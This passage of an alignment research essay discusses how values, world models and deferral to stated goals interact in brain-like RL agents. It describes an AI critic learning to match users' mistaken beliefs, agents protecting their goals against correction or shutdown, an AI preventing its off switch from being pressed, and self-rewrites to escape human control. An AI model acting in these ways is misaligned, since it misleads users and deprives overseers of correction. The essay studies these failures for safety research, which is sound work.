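Ngo and Ruthenis describe how an agent's idea of its goals might develop, but an idea of a goal doesn't by itself cause the agent to act. Byrnes has argued this in discussions with two other researchers who treat human values largely as learned concepts.

Beren Millidge holds that the cortex learns a model of the world by prediction, and that reward learning then operates on the concepts in that model. This would explain how people come to want something as abstract as justice when no built-in reward detects it. He calls such values linguistic, meaning abstract concepts that mostly correspond to words. Byrnes doubts that words matter much but agrees with most of the rest. He says social drives and the situations he has been in led him to think well of acting with integrity, and he now feels some motivation to do so even when he is certain nobody would find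 out.

Millidge also thinks that long-term planning is a skill the prefrontal cortex has to learn, and he observes that many people would like explicit planning to govern more of their behaviour than it does. These people seem to want their value function to defer to their stated goals more than it does. Byrnes's explanation is that ordinary desires come from hunger, tiredness, sex and hundreds of other sources, whereas desires about which desires to have come disproportionately from the drive for social status. The latter are simpler and more consistent because they have mostly one source. So when someone's stated goals look more coherent than her behaviour, this may reflect whom she wants to impress more than better judgement in her world model.

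John Wentworth's proposal is further from Byrnes's view. He treats values as hidden variables in the world model, which a person never observes directly and has to estimate from evidence, as a doctor infers an infection from a fever. He had assumed that these estimates drive a person's decisions.

Byrnes answered that every account needs some ingredient that, almost by definition, leads the agent to act when it scores high. If that ingredient is a variable in the world model labelled "value", something has to attach the label to that variable and no other. It is also unclear what would happen in a mind whose world model had no suitable variable. Fish and very young children presumably have no concept of their own values, yet they make decisions all the time. Byrnes therefore puts the value function outside the world model, in the striatum. An adult's world model may include a representation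 of her value function, but the representation is distinct from the function itself, just as her mental image of her arm is distinct from her arm.

Wentworth partly changed his mind because people sometimes act against their values while aware that they are doing so. If estimated values drove decisions, nobody would notice such a conflict while acting. He tentatively concluded that neither values nor estimates of them connect directly to moment-to-moment decisions, though he still thinks the brain has some built-in structure for modelling what it values.

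This is a strong reason to think that deferral is never complete in people. When someone eats a fourth biscuit while thinking that she shouldn't, her value function isn't following her explicit judgment. But deferral could still be partial, and the human case provides little evidence about an AI whose value function has learned from millions of cases in which its explicit estimates were right.

### An optimiser inside the thought generator

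Another reason Byrnes doubted Towards_Keeperhood's opening worry about a separate optimizer inside the thought generator was that growing one there would be very inefficient. A working agent needs ways to learn values, try out plans in imagination and replay experience. In an actor-critic system the programmers have already built these, so the world model's learning process would have to recreate all three. He also thought the problem would be easy to mitigate if it did arise.

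The Sokoban agent described earlier learned to plan without a built-in planner, so training can evidently produce some of that apparatus. But training favored a planner there because the agent lacked one. Byrnes's argument applies to systems that already have a planner, where a second would add little.

Deferral avoids this objection because it doesn't need a second agent. The planning machinery is the agent's own, and the goal is the agent's honest guess about what it wants. Towards_Keeperhood said this seemed to him more or less an inner optimizer, and he expected Byrnes to call it an aligned one. Byrnes instead described the example in terms of valence. If someone habitually thinks self-reflective thoughts, which is roughly what people mean by not being impulsive, the valence of those thoughts will largely determine what she does. The same value function still sets that valence, based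 on the same history of rewards.

An agent can pursue a far-future goal through both the valence attached to its thoughts and its world model's estimates. The value function makes the thought "this serves my goal" attractive, while the world model determines what serves the goal and, to some extent, what the goal is. A designer who examined only the value function would find a large weight on "this serves my goal" but learn very little about what the agent would do.

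### What designers would have to get right

If deferral is rare, alignment depends mostly on what the value function learns to rate highly. Towards_Keeperhood himself analyses the problem this way in *[Advanced Intro to AI Alignment] 2. What Values May an AI Learn?*, published in January 2026. He considers a simple chatbot whose critic learns to predict, from the model's internal thoughts, how human judges will reward each answer. He says current language models don't work like this, but the example shows why rewarding good behaviour may not produce good values.

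Suppose the judges try to reward honesty. The critic could learn to lower its score whenever an answer differs from what the model believes, or whenever it differs from what the model thinks the user believes. The two rules are similarly complicated. As an invented example, suppose the user is wrong about 10 questions in every 100 and rewards any answer she thinks is true. Honest answers earn reward on the other 90, and perhaps on 3 more where they change her mind. Answers that match her existing beliefs earn reward on all 100. The second rule predicts reward better, so training favours it.

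Towards_Keeperhood mentions two ways to make a critic less likely to value reward itself. Developers could keep the AI from learning about its training, or they could stop training the critic once it has good values, so that it can't drift toward valuing reward. The second would also prevent the correction that Byrnes described with the jazz listener, because a critic that is no longer trained can't lower the value it assigns to a stated goal that has begun to go wrong.

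Byrnes's *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* also proposes working on the value function directly. If someone's brain suddenly gave the moon a much higher valence than friendship, justice or food, even long reflection alone would lead her toward plans and philosophies that involve the moon. Byrnes suggests that designers could give the concept "human flourishing" a similarly high valence in an AGI. In 2025 he said he had become somewhat more sceptical of this approach.

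The plan depends on valence continuing to govern reflection, as it does in the moon example. If deferral is strong, it also depends on what the AGI comes to think human flourishing consists of. Its concept of flourishing could have the valence the AGI's designers intended while the content of the concept changed, as the breeder's idea of her life's work changed on the way to the warehouse.

If deferral is common in very capable systems, designers also have to get right how a system describes its goals and extends them to situations it has never met. Towards_Keeperhood's January post treats this as a problem even for an AI that has learned to be helpful. It is fairly clear what being helpful means when a user wants a recipe, but much less clear what it means for a superintelligence whose choices affect the whole future. He thinks an adequate goal at that scale would have to resemble *coherent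 extrapolated volition*, roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, and he regards this as too complex to aim for soon.

Rewarding the right behaviour can't fully solve this second problem, because different extensions of a goal may lead to the same behaviour everywhere the designers can test. Deferral might help in one respect, because a system could report a stated goal, though its reports might be unreliable, as the experiments with hidden hints showed. Researchers could look for deferral more directly by changing an agent's belief about its goal while leaving its history of rewards alone. If its plans followed the new belief, and kept following it when the results brought no reward, the value function would be deferring to a stored goal.

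### Keeping a goal and accepting correction

An agent that pursues a stored goal has a reason to protect it, as Towards_Keeperhood's story suggested. If the nursery agent's owners replaced its goal with growing wheat, it would raise fewer chestnuts, so the replacement is bad by its current standards. This reason to protect the goal conflicts with corrigibility, the willingness to let people correct the AI or shut it down. A corrigible AI in the narrow sense also wouldn't try to get people to press its off switch.

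Valence doesn't automatically produce the same resistance, because an agent that never represents its goal as something it could lose won't think of defending it. But a clever agent of Byrnes's kind can notice that a change to its own weights would lead to less of what it likes, and the thought of the change would then have negative valence. The deferring agent would protect its goal more systematically, as a matter of policy, including the parts it isn't thinking about.

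*Consequentialism & corrigibility* reviews why researchers have found it hard to write a goal that includes accepting correction. One method makes an AI indifferent to whether anyone presses its off switch, but the AI then has no reason to repair the switch if it breaks. Another has the AI defer to its human overseer by wanting whatever she wants. An AI that treats her goals as a fact to discover might refuse to shut down, kill her by taking her brain apart to learn exactly what she wanted, and then provide it.

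Byrnes's alternative is a hypothetical AI that likes plans in which there will be many paperclips and the humans will remain in control. One objection is that the AI might rewrite itself to drop the second preference. Byrnes answers that it would first have to plan the rewrite, and a plan to escape human control would get a low score because it fits the concept "the humans will remain in control" very badly. The AI's tendency to preserve its goals would then benefit people, because the AI would be protecting its corrigibility. He admits that this argument doesn't cover an AI that changes itself by accident.

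A commenter asked how the AI would combine the two preferences. If it gives control very little weight, it may take many small steps that each leave people slightly less able to stop it, but too much weight may make it useless. The commenter also doubted that the concept would stay the same in a more intelligent system. An AI that was only roughly corrigible might try to work out what corrigibility really means, and that reasoning could undermine the version it started with. A stated goal has the same problem, since a concept that works well as a source of valence may change once the agent reasons about its definition.

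Byrnes replied that he was disputing the claim that this line of research is hopeless, not offering a plan he knew would work. He thinks a future AI could recognise whether people are in control without a formal definition, as people recognise what it is to go to a football game. The commenter thought a concept too fuzzy to write down even for a toy example might contain contradictions that a powerful optimizer would find.

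The preferences of someone who wants a corrigible AI are easy to get wrong, even with a reasonable description, as another exchange on the same page shows. Byrnes suggested that such a person would most prefer not to press the off switch, next prefer to press it and have the AI turn off, and least prefer to press it and have the AI stay on. A commenter pointed out that an AI with this ranking would have a reason to make sure he never pressed the switch, by persuasion or by force. Byrnes presumably wants pressing the switch to cause the AI to turn off, whether or not he presses it, and a ranking of what actually happens doesn't express that.

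The mistake would matter more in an agent that defers, because an agent that had learned to follow its stated goal over its other reactions would carry out the ranking as written. If the ranking were one source of valence among many, the thought of holding his hand away from the switch might still repel the agent for other reasons, provided its training had given it any.
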